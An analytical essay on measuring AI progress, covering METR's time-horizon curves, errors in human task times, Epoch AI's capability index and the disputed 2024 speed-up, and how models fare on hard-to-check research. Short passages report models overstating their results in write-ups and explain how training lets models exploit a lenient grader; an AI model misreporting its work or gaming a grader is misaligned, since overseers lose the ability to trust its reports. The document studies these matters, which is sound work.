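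Even doublings may not be equal to one another. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this in October with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces:

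$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the ability of the AI system, and $f$ converts human time into difficulty for AI. In METR's version, $f$ is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian required only that $f$ never decrease, and used the same $f$ for every system.

The fitted curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take a person half an hour were only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take a few minutes. A small improvement in a system can therefore raise its time horizon from about 2 minutes to about 30.

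Suppose that each doubling of the time a task takes humans normally adds one unit of difficulty, but that going from 2 to 30 minutes adds only half a unit in total. A system that gains half a unit of ability could then go from a 2-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, almost four doublings. Starting from 30 minutes, the same gain would take it only to 42. The real curve isn't exactly like this, but Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

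This mainly affects systems from the GPT-4 period, when frontier horizons were a few minutes long. A rise from 4 to 15 minutes looks like two doublings on METR's chart, but the better-fitting curve shows only a small improvement in the chance of success at every task length. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves are nearly the same, so the flat stretch doesn't account for the Opus 4.6 result.

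Good evidence favors the new curve. Nguyen and Fithian fitted each method to some families of tasks and used it to predict results on the rest. Their two models beat the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures they tried. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, which they describe as an entirely empirical finding.

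They also found something close to Lewis's relabelled score. Their more detailed model estimates abilities without converting them to human time, and when they rescaled those abilities, the results almost exactly matched METR's published horizons ($R^2 = 0.996$). METR's chart may therefore be a good record of relative ability on these tasks even where its minutes are wrong.

The data ended in May 2026, before METR added longer tasks. The curve may not stay nearly straight beyond 30 hours. If it has another flat stretch there, a modest improvement in some future model will look like a leap from days to weeks. If it gets steeper, a real advance will barely move the horizon. METR or anyone with its data could check by fitting the spline to the new tasks before interpreting the next big rise.

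### Errors in the human times

The human times are rough. Barry estimated that 80 per cent of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80 per cent of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest times are especially likely to be overestimates, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30 per cent, though he couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60 per cent cut.

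*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) re-analysed the trend to account for this uncertainty. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised them by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

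If METR's contractors were all twice as slow as they should be, every task would seem twice as long and every horizon would double. Each point on the chart would move up by one doubling, and the slope would stay the same. The slope would change only if the proportional error varied with task length. For example, if long tasks were overestimated by a larger factor than short ones, recent models' horizons would be inflated the most and progress would look too fast.

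The task lengths could contain such an error. If more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, those tasks would look too short and progress would look too slow. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data. Kwa reports a similar concern from his colleague Tom Cunningham. Most of the longer tasks have only estimated times, so a consistent mistake in the estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

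Changing the definition of the horizon has a much larger effect than correcting the times. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* used METR's human data to find the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than the human testers. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the usual one over the same period. It grew faster because success rates fall with task length for both humans and models, so a small improvement in the model moves the point where their curves cross a long way. If the human curve is half as steep as the model's on METR's scale, each doubling of the usual horizon quadruples the new one.

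For a forecaster who keeps to the 50 per cent definition, an error in the estimated horizon has a fairly small effect on the forecast date. Growth from 27 hours to 167 hours (roughly a month of full-time work) takes 2.6 doublings, or about nine and a half months at METR's latest rate. An error in the horizon by a factor of 2.3 would shift the date of reaching 167 hours by a little over four months, and a 10 per cent error in the doubling time would shift it by one month.

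The bigger risk is that the trend changes shape. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fits four reasonable curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. The curves match the past about equally well, but their forecasts differ greatly.

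## Combining benchmarks into one index and testing whether the trend broke in 2024

Data from benchmarks outside METR's suite could help to choose between such curves. Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into one number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best score on this index has risen about twice as fast since 2024 as it did before. The dispute is over how much of that speed-up came from better models and how much from a change in the tests.

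### From test scores to one capability number

Because single benchmarks saturate too quickly to follow AI for long, Ho and colleagues joined many of them together with item response theory, the family of methods to which METR's curve also belongs. In their version, the models are the test takers and each benchmark counts as a single question. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula behind the ECI:

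$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is its discrimination, which sets how sharply the score rises with capability. This is the curve used earlier for the bunched and spread tasks, except that the discrimination is adjustable instead of fixed at 4.

To get from a score $p$ back to capability, one turns the formula round:

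$$C_m - D_b = \frac{1}{\alpha_b}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If a benchmark has a discrimination of 1, a model that scores 27 per cent is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, and a model that scores 88 per cent is two units above it, so the two models are three units apart.

The same two scores can correspond to very different capability gaps on other benchmarks. On the ECI's published scale, where Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, the puzzle test ARC-AGI has a discrimination of 0.21, so a rise from 27 to 88 per cent requires a gain of about 14 ECI points. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, has nearly the same difficulty but a discrimination of only 0.08, so the same rise requires about 37 points. *A benchmark is a sensor* attributes such differences to how widely a benchmark's questions vary in difficulty, as with the bunched and spread tasks.

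### How a new benchmark gets its place on the old scale

Models tested on two benchmarks let us put both benchmarks on the same scale. Suppose an old and a new benchmark both have a discrimination of 1, and the old one has a difficulty of 0.

| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | – | −1 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| C | – | 88% | 5 |

The old benchmark puts A at −1 and B at 2. Since B scored 27 per cent on the new benchmark, that benchmark's difficulty must be 3, which puts C at 5. C comes out six units above A, although they have no test in common.

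This depends on knowing the new benchmark's discrimination. If the discrimination were 2, the same scores would put the new benchmark's difficulty at 2.5 and C at 3.5, so the gain from B to C would shrink from 3 units to 1.5. Estimating discrimination requires scores on both benchmarks from at least two models of different ability, and from more models if the scores are noisy. Much of the argument about 2024 depends on how well the available scores determine discrimination.

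The real index has far more links than this. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, up from 41 in an earlier version of the documentation, and reports capabilities for 264 models. Epoch AI first rescales the results so that guessing scores zero and a perfect model scores one. For example, the first version of FrontierMath's easier tiers had errors in 43 per cent of its problems, so Epoch AI treats 57 per cent as full marks. If Epoch AI has several results for a model at different settings, it uses the highest.

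Every update re-estimates everything at once, so a model's estimated capability can change long after its release. Llama 3-70B's estimate rose from 119.1 to 122.6 between the two analyses of the 2024 break described below, although the model itself hadn't changed.

### The Bayesian revision of November 2026

Epoch AI used to look for the single set of capabilities, difficulties and discriminations that best matched the scores. On 4 November 2026, it published a Bayesian replacement by Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry. This starts with a wide range of possible values for each quantity and uses the scores to narrow the range. Epoch AI reports the average of the remaining values, along with a 90 per cent credible interval, which has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value if the method's assumptions hold.

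The revision also allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others, and assumes less scatter in scores near 0 or 100 per cent. A model now needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 fix the scale, so their positions on it have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

These changes make the uncertainty estimates more believable, but the method still assumes that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve, apart from its position and steepness. It also still pulls the benchmarks' discriminations towards one another, although the scores now partly determine how strongly. Both of Epoch AI's estimates of the 2024 break come from the older version of the method.

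### Two estimates of the break

The paper by Ho and colleagues described a linear rise and didn't report a break. The average gain was about 12 points a year on the ECI's scale, roughly the improvement from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

Epoch AI then tested whether the trend's slope had changed, using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It kept the 17 that had set a record and fitted two connected straight lines to them. The best fit had the lines meeting at 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after, or 1.85 times as steep.

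The bent line scored better than a single straight one on two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, the bent line scored better 90 per cent of the time on one criterion and about 80 per cent on the other. The size and date of the speed-up were much less certain, with 90 per cent intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 times and March 2023 to August 2024. In simulations, Ho and colleagues had reliably detected a doubling of pace within two to three months, but real releases are fewer and messier than simulated ones.

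In September 2026, Epoch AI published a second estimate, with separate trend lines for non-reasoning and reasoning models. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Reasoning models improved by 14 points a year, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024.

The two estimates differ partly because the first analysis required its two trend lines to meet, so it couldn't show a jump. In the second analysis, the line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 on the day OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and the line for non-reasoning models stood at 132.6. That gap of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the earlier rate. When the lines have to meet, the steeper one must start earlier to make up the gap, which helps explain why the first estimate put the break five months before any reasoning model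 came out.

The starting date also affects the estimated pace before the supposed break. In the first analysis, the record rose from 109, set by Google's GLaM in December 2021, to 126 with GPT-4 in March 2023. That is more than 13 points a year, nearly as fast as after the supposed break, though the early figures are rough and GLaM's could be anything from 89 to 116. The record then hardly moved for almost a year, until Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by less than a point. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls GPT-4's time at the top of the index a record run. Averaging the fast period with the flat one gives about 8 points a year, while starting at GPT-4 leaves out the fast period and gives 6.

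Finally, the second analysis sorts models by type, so GPT-4.5 stays on the slow line even though reasoning models had already overtaken it. The first analysis left GPT-4.5 out because it never held the record. The April date therefore probably reflects both the end of the standstill after GPT-4 and the arrival of reasoning models, and "the trend broke in 2024" can refer to either event.

### Eight curves and four measures

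Between those two estimates, Epoch AI published a broader test, the April 2026 study mentioned at the start of this report. Epoch AI asked which of eight curves best predicted later results on four measures of AI capability:

- the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50 per cent time horizon, from Time Horizon 1.1
- a mathematics index, which combined answers to individual questions from an easier test called MATH Level 5, a mock version of the AIME school competition, FrontierMath and a collection called MathArena
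- an index of results on WeirdML's individual problems

In the table of curves, $y$ is the measure and $t$ is the number of years since the first result.

| Curve | Formula | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | $a + bt$ | Constant progress |
| Reasoning split | A separate $a + bt$ for each kind of model | A jump and a new slope |
| Line with an optional break | One line, or two with one break between them | A change at a date chosen from the data |
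| Log-augmented line | $a + t(b + c\ln t)$ | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | $a + b(t+t_0)^p$ | Acceleration at a rate set by $p$ |
| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ | Growth by a constant factor |
| Hyperbolic | $a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | Growth to infinity by a fixed date |

Because the time horizons were already logarithms, an exponential curve for them means that the doubling time itself keeps shrinking.

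Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways to see whether the choice of models affected the answer. The first used every model that set a record on release. The second used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. The third used the best score available each day, which stays flat between releases. The fourth joined successive records with sloping lines, so that a burst of small releases wouldn't look like faster progress.

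Epoch AI tested how well each curve could forecast. It fitted the curve to the earliest results, measured its errors in predicting the later ones, then added one more result and repeated the process. It had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly on their errors over the following six months. It then left out single results, or blocks of a tenth of the daily data, to check whether the same curve still performed best.

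Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up, and this conclusion held for all four ways of preparing the data. Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models predicted best across those three measures. In that fit, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves also predicted well on individual measures, so the evidence that progress was faster than linear is much stronger than the evidence for any particular rate.

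On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in training. But WeirdML had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

The three measures that sped up draw heavily on programming and mathematics, which developers have targeted and where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI therefore warns that the speed-up may not extend much beyond these fields. The term "reasoning models" covers several changes that came within a few months of one another, including more training by trial and error and more computing power used for each answer. It isn't possible to tell from the study which of these changes mattered.

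Despite its success at prediction, the reasoning split is a good description of the change once it had begun, not a forecast of it. A forecaster in June 2024 had no reasoning models to fit a line to and couldn't have known that the category would matter.

A refit of METR's data gives weaker support for a break in 2024. Korenblit, a data science student, allowed for errors in the human task times and found a bend early that year. The bent line got 64 per cent of the statistical weight against a straight line, which Korenblit calls a lean rather than a clear win.

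### The case that the tests changed

Lewis, whose doubts about capability scales came up in the previous section, offers another explanation for the 2024 break. Just as reasoning models arrived, benchmark makers released many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the tasks those models were best at. The ECI's measure of general capability may therefore have come to give more weight to progress in reasoning.

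Lewis's main evidence is that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards discriminate about 1.5 times as sharply on average as older ones. The older version of the ECI pulled the benchmarks' discrimination values towards one another, and when Lewis turned that off, the ratio rose to about 2. He also notes that WeirdML, the measure without a speed-up, is a single benchmark with low discrimination. Of the four main benchmarks in the mathematics index, only MATH Level 5 predates 2024, and it discriminates 30 to 40 per cent less sharply than the others.

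Lewis finds a similar boundary in METR's suite, where the short SWAA tasks meet the longer HCAST ones. The $p^n$ formula implies that tasks made up of many short actions should discriminate more sharply between models than single actions do. If so, a steadily improving model would appear to improve faster once it had mastered the short tasks. On Lewis's chart, progress bends upwards when models pass about a quarter of the suite, roughly where the short tasks run out. He calls the evidence for his explanation far from conclusive.

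### How well that explanation holds up

Higher discrimination in new benchmarks can't change the ECI's trend by itself, because the formula divides by discrimination. In the earlier example, raising the new benchmark's discrimination from 1 to 2 halved the gain that its scores implied. A false speed-up appears only if the method underestimates the new benchmarks' discrimination.

Lewis's figures suggest a limit on that error. If new benchmarks are twice as sharp as old ones but the index treats them as only 1.5 times as sharp, it would overstate gains on the new benchmarks by a third. Even if every gain after the break came from new benchmarks, the error would produce a speed-up of 1.33 times. Epoch AI's central estimates are 1.85 and, using unrounded slopes, about 2.2. The error could therefore explain a good part of the speed-up but probably not all of it, although 1.33 is just inside the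 first estimate's interval.

A shift towards reasoning tests wouldn't necessarily bend the index's trend line either. Suppose models have always gained one unit a year in factual knowledge and two in reasoning. Scores would rise faster on new, reasoning-heavy tests than on old ones. But the method would estimate this difference from the models that took both kinds of test and give the new tests a higher discrimination, which would keep the index straight.

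The index would speed up if progress in reasoning did. Suppose both skills gained one unit a year until 2024, after which reasoning gained three a year and the other skill still gained one. An index that gave reasoning a quarter of the weight would then rise 1.5 times as fast as before, and one that gave it three quarters would rise 2.5 times as fast. The break would be real in both cases, but its size would depend on the choice of tests. I think this is the most plausible version of Lewis's point, and it is compatible with most of what Epoch AI found.

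The version in which no skill sped up requires poor links between old and new tests, and there is some evidence that the links were poor. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) rebuilt the index with four abilities instead of one, on a larger collection of benchmarks. Only 6 per cent of the possible pairs of test taker and benchmark had a score. One of the four abilities, "Legacy QA", rests on older question-answering tests, and the eight benchmarks that defined it most purely had no results from models later than mid-2024. So evaluators stopped using one family of tests at about the time another arrived, when it would have been most useful to have many models scored on both.

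The four-ability version also predicted missing scores much better than a single index did, which supports Lewis's premise that one number hides differences between skills. Part of the improvement may come from the human test takers in the data, whose strengths differ greatly from those of AI models. The results also depended on extra assumptions, without which repeated runs produced different sets of abilities.

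The other measures in Epoch AI's study only partly help decide between the two accounts. WeirdML's lack of a bend fits both, since Lewis would expect none in a single unchanged benchmark, and Epoch AI would expect none on tasks that developers hadn't trained for. The mathematics index is better evidence of a real change because its speed-up can't come from adding coding tests to the mixture, but it still has harder and sharper tests at the top than at the bottom.

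For METR's suite, the timing fits Lewis's account. SWAA supplied 66 of the original 170 tasks, or 39 per cent. In the results that Epoch AI used for its first estimate, GPT-4 averaged 36 per cent in March 2023, GPT-4 Turbo 37 per cent in April 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 48 per cent in June 2024. The best models therefore stayed near 39 per cent for a year before they passed it. But METR's results alone can't rule out a real standstill followed by a real speed-up, which would produce the same pattern.

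The measures are also not independent, because METR's time horizons, WeirdML and most of the mathematics benchmarks are among the ECI's 59 inputs. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points on the ECI corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 130 days, almost exactly METR's figure for the period since 2023. Because the time horizons help determine the ECI, this match is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measures would be.

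Progress in mathematics and coding probably sped up, and the first reasoning models probably brought a jump in performance. The evidence that AI in general began to improve twice as fast is much weaker.

Running old models on new tests would provide the most useful new data. Evaluators could give GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and other non-reasoning models the main benchmarks released since 2024, and estimate each benchmark's discrimination from those models alone. They could then fix those values and place the reasoning models on the resulting scale. The speed-up would disappear if Lewis is right that the tests produced it, and remain if the models themselves changed. Many old models would score near zero on the hardest tests, so this would work only for benchmarks with enough easy questions.

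A second experiment would run current models on older tests that still have room for improvement and don't reward long reasoning, such as recall of obscure facts. If scores on these tests began rising faster, that would be good evidence for a general speed-up, but if they kept rising at the old rate, the speed-up would be limited to reasoning.

### Checks to run before reporting a break

An analyst can remove all the coding benchmarks and estimate the index again, then do the same with mathematics. If the break disappears when one category is removed, it came from that category. The choice of categories also affects rankings. In September 2026, Epoch AI put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the general index, by 166 to 164, but behind it on software engineering, by 164 to 167.

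Epoch AI's published scores for mathematics and software can't replace this check, because they use the general index's scale. A mathematics score of 160 means a model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected for a model with a general score of 160. Any distortion in the general scale could therefore carry over to these scores, so the analyst has to build the smaller index from scratch.

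One way to test for a break is to use a fixed set of benchmarks with results from both before and after it, leaving out any added later. This removes the effect of new tests, but scores on a fixed set eventually approach their maximum, which can hide a real speed-up. Using two overlapping sets, one covering 2023 to 2025 and another 2024 to 2026, would reduce that problem. Another option is to score each model only on benchmarks that already existed when it came out. Nobody could then have designed the tests around that model's strengths, although its developer may have trained it on them.

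One check is to change the **link function**, the curve that converts capability into a score. The logistic curve is a convention, and the choice of curve matters most near the ends of the scale. With a logistic curve, the capability gain from 88 to 98 per cent is about 64 per cent as large as the gain from 27 to 88, compared with only 16 per cent with a straight line. A break that depends on models scoring above 90 per cent may therefore depend on the curve too.

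Lewis expects the 2024 speed-up to remain if the same alternative curve is fitted to every benchmark. His deeper objection is that different benchmarks may need curves of different shapes, since there is no obvious reason why chess puzzles and science questions should share one. An analyst could test this by varying the shapes slightly and seeing how much the trend bends. Nobody should put much weight on a break that small changes can create or remove while still fitting the scores, but if only extreme changes can do so, the objection is much weaker.

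Readers can test the effect of the start date in a few minutes with published figures. The table shows Epoch AI's September 2026 line for non-reasoning models, refitted with different first models. The line for reasoning models stays at 14.2 points a year in every case.

| First model on the non-reasoning line | Points a year | Speed-up | Jump in September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 6.4 | 2.2 times | 4.7 points |
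| Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 10.8 | 1.3 times | 4.9 points |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 10.5 | 1.4 times | 4.8 points |

Leaving out GPT-4 alone removes most of the change in slope, because non-reasoning models were already improving quickly from early 2024. GPT-4 arguably should stay in, since progress was slow in the year after its release and a line that starts after a slow period will look steep. But a claim that the pace of progress more than doubled shouldn't depend on one model. The jump is the more robust finding because it hardly changes in any of the three versions. Dropping o1-mini, the first model on the reasoning line, lowers that line's slope only from 14.2 to 13.9 points a year.

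## Comparing coding and mathematics with research judgement and everyday work

The speed-up that Epoch AI found in 2024 came mostly from programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Forecasts of rapid AI progress also depend on work that a computer can't easily check, such as choosing a research question. By November 2026, the best models matched or beat skilled people at much of the checkable work but usually fell short at the hard-to-check work. It is less clear whether they are also improving more slowly there.

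### Why training favours checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The model attempts a task many times, a grader gives each attempt a reward, and the training program adjusts the model so that the actions in its better attempts become more likely. In one common version, the size and direction of the adjustment for attempt $i$ depend on its advantage,

$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

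where $r_i$ is the attempt's reward and $\bar{r}$ is the average reward for that task. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming problem and two pass the tests. If a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, each pass has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. A developer can repeat this for millions of attempts without anyone reading the code.

Now suppose the grader is a person who gives the wrong verdict with probability $q$. The average difference in reward between a good attempt and a bad one shrinks from 1 to

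$$(1-q) - q = 1 - 2q$$

If the grader is wrong 30 per cent of the time on both correct and incorrect answers, it rewards 70 per cent of correct answers and 30 per cent of incorrect ones, a difference of 0.4. Training then needs about six times as many attempts ($1/0.4^2$) to get as clear a signal as it would from a grader that made no errors.

Expert verdicts on research are noisy. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments in which the AI conference NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review.

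Delay is probably a bigger obstacle than noise. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues spent six days on each paper, and a thorough expert review takes days more. If a coding attempt takes ten minutes including the tests, a developer could run 864 of them one after another in six days.

A grader's consistent mistakes harm training more than random ones, because the model learns to exploit them. Kirgis and colleagues let their two agents use several AI reviewing tools. The most lenient tool recommended accepting early drafts that the others criticised heavily, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. Training a model on that tool's verdicts would teach it to write papers the tool accepts, whether or not the research is good.

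Subjects such as mathematics and coding include both checkable and uncheckable work. A computer can check a formal proof, but not whether the theorem was worth proving. It can test whether a program works, but not as easily whether the next programmer will understand it. Skills learned on checkable tasks may also carry over to others, so this account of training predicts that AI will still improve at uncheckable work, but more slowly.

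### Time horizons on nine benchmarks

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives the main early evidence on other kinds of task. It estimates time horizons on nine benchmarks, in areas such as science questions, mathematics contests, video understanding, self-driving and operating a computer through its screen.

The median doubling time was about four months, close to METR's figure for software since 2024, but doubling times ranged from 2.5 to 17 months. Over a year, a horizon grows 28-fold at the fastest rate, eightfold at the median and 1.6-fold at the slowest.

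The horizons themselves differed even more. Most areas were roughly level with software, but horizons for operating a computer were up to about 100 times shorter. If two categories have the same doubling time $D$ and one has a horizon $k$ times shorter, it trails by

$$\text{lag} = D \log_2 k$$

With $k = 100$ and a doubling time of four months, the lag is about 27 months. That is how long this trend takes to cover a hundredfold gap, even though a gap that large sounds like a different kind of technology. METR describes the trends in other domains as similar exponentials at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

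The benchmarks in the comparison differed much more in subject than in how easily their answers could be checked, since a computer could mark nearly all of them. The comparison is good evidence that exponential growth isn't limited to software, but little evidence about judgement.

METR also rated the tasks in its original software suite for "messiness", using 16 features of real work, such as limited resources, other agents and single mistakes that ruin the result. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that no model in that study succeeded on more than 30 per cent of the messier half. He argues that this should have been the headline result because those tasks were the most realistic. Even those tasks, however, were scored automatically. The figure is a good reason for caution about how capable models were in early 2025, but a success rate at one date can't show how fast they were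 improving.

### Tasks that people had to judge

METR's November 2026 update added tasks that need human judges. Newsroom America describes two of them. In the first, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the second, models scored philosophical arguments, and METR compared their performance with humans'.

The staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, and the models were worse than humans at scoring the arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

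The test designs had improved, though. METR rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". That bar must be lower than being useful to METR, because otherwise the two findings would contradict each other.

Lewis's objection about scales applies here. The ratings show that newer models are better, but nobody can compare a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" with a doubling every 3.6 months. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. If staff chose between pairs of designs without knowing which model or person wrote each, their choices would give a finer scale and show whether the gap between models and people was closing.

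A single model can show the same split. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had tested before had failed. On an open-ended research task, the same model made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise.

### Opposite results under the label "research"

"Research" covers both kinds of work. In a first attempt to list what AI research and development involves, Epoch AI identified more than sixty tasks in six categories. Studies that seem to disagree about whether AI can do research have usually tested different tasks.

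*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests only how well a model designs experiments and interprets the results. Its eight problems cover topics such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models, and each has a numerical score to improve. The model described its experiments in words, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, carried them out on a single graphics processor (GPU). Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two to a problem, and the best attempt at each problem became the standard.

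The main result is a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 20 hours of GPU time to reach a score that the model reaches in 10, the multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost.

Kirgis and colleagues tested whole projects by giving an agent the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, \$3,000 for running the model and extra money for GPUs. They asked researchers who had written the papers to grade the results. The agents searched the literature, repaired broken GPU set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. Nearly all the researchers the team surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, but people had to fix only one bug.

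The research itself was poor, with one paper scoring 2 and the other 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Automated reviews identified many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

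The agents in that study ran on Opus 4.8, which Jaffe and Sherburn also tested on designing experiments. It had a multiplier of 0.84 on that task, statistically indistinguishable from the best human attempts. So the same model was close to expert level at one research task and far below a publishable standard at another.

The most likely reason is that Jaffe and Sherburn had already chosen the problem, the measure of success and the test data, whereas Kirgis's agents had to choose their own measures and data. The experts objected to those choices. One called a measure potentially circular and thought the agent had hand-picked the traits it studied.

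Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. But GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, failed in nearly all the same ways when it repeated one of the projects.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) describes a test of invention in which Epoch AI asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so we can't tell from their results whether the ability to invent had improved.

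A computer could score these inventions, so ease of checking doesn't explain every weakness. The comparison is also harsh, because Epoch AI chose a method that had worked, and most human attempts at a new training method presumably fail. A fair comparison would require knowing how often human researchers with the same budget would match that method.

The same caution applies to *TasteVal*'s finding on novelty. Jaffe and Sherburn used a model to label 540 of the models' submissions by novelty, and found none with a truly new component. None of the human submissions had one either. About 72 per cent of these combined known methods, 20 per cent tuned an existing one and 8 per cent modified one. People didn't need to invent anything to do well on these problems.

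Choosing research ideas is another distinct task. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals from AI agents with the work that human researchers later did in four fields. The agents could find the general directions but were much worse at turning them into the concrete approaches that people pursued. Kirgis's experts had similarly noticed that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own.

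| Study | What the AI had to do | What was already fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Design and interpret experiments | Problem, score and test data | 2.3 times the best humans' efficiency |
| Owen | Invent a training method | Goal and score | 15% and 2% of the human gain |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Answer an open question and write a paper | Only the question | Engineering done, both papers rejected |
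| *IdeaTaste* | Propose research | Only the field | Well short of human researchers |

A headline about "AI research ability" could cite any row.

### Two trends from the same experiments

Even within *TasteVal*, whether progress looks continuous depends on the measure. The compute multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months up to December 2025, and has doubled every 3 months since then. But the models' final scores, relative to the experts', doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant break.

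Diminishing returns could reconcile the two. Suppose the final score grows with computing power $C$ as $C^{\gamma}$. Then

$$\gamma = \frac{\text{doubling time of the compute multiplier}}{\text{doubling time of the final score}}$$

Since December 2025 that ratio has been $3.0/14.6$, or about 0.2, so doubling the computing power raises the score by only 15 per cent. Before then it was about 0.96, and doubling the computing power nearly doubled the score. If early gains on a problem are easy and later ones hard, models whose final scores improve steadily will seem to accelerate when progress is measured in compute once they reach the hard part. The test for a break in final scores gave $p = 0.12$, so a smaller speed-up in those scores is still possible.

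Both measures are valid, but they suit different needs. A laboratory that is short of GPUs cares how much computing power a good researcher saves, while one with a fixed budget cares how good the final result is. The choice of measure can change a forecast substantially. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster compute trend into one forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, partly because their problems were small and easy to score.

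### Whether real work lags the benchmarks 33-fold

Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that charts like METR's greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He estimated METR-style time horizons from models' ECI scores and compared them with horizons on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent success, the estimates for matching models were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

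For the best models on 1 September, without matching, Naam's estimate was 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons work out to about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

Documents from OpenAI and Google support the direction of the gap. Naam's OpenAI data come from *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026. According to Newsroom America, the paper reports that OpenAI's models did worse on tasks set by employees than on METR's original suite, which is easier to check. Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated AI research as a whole, although it is automating parts of it.

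The size of the gap is much less secure, because the two sides of the comparison differ in at least three ways.

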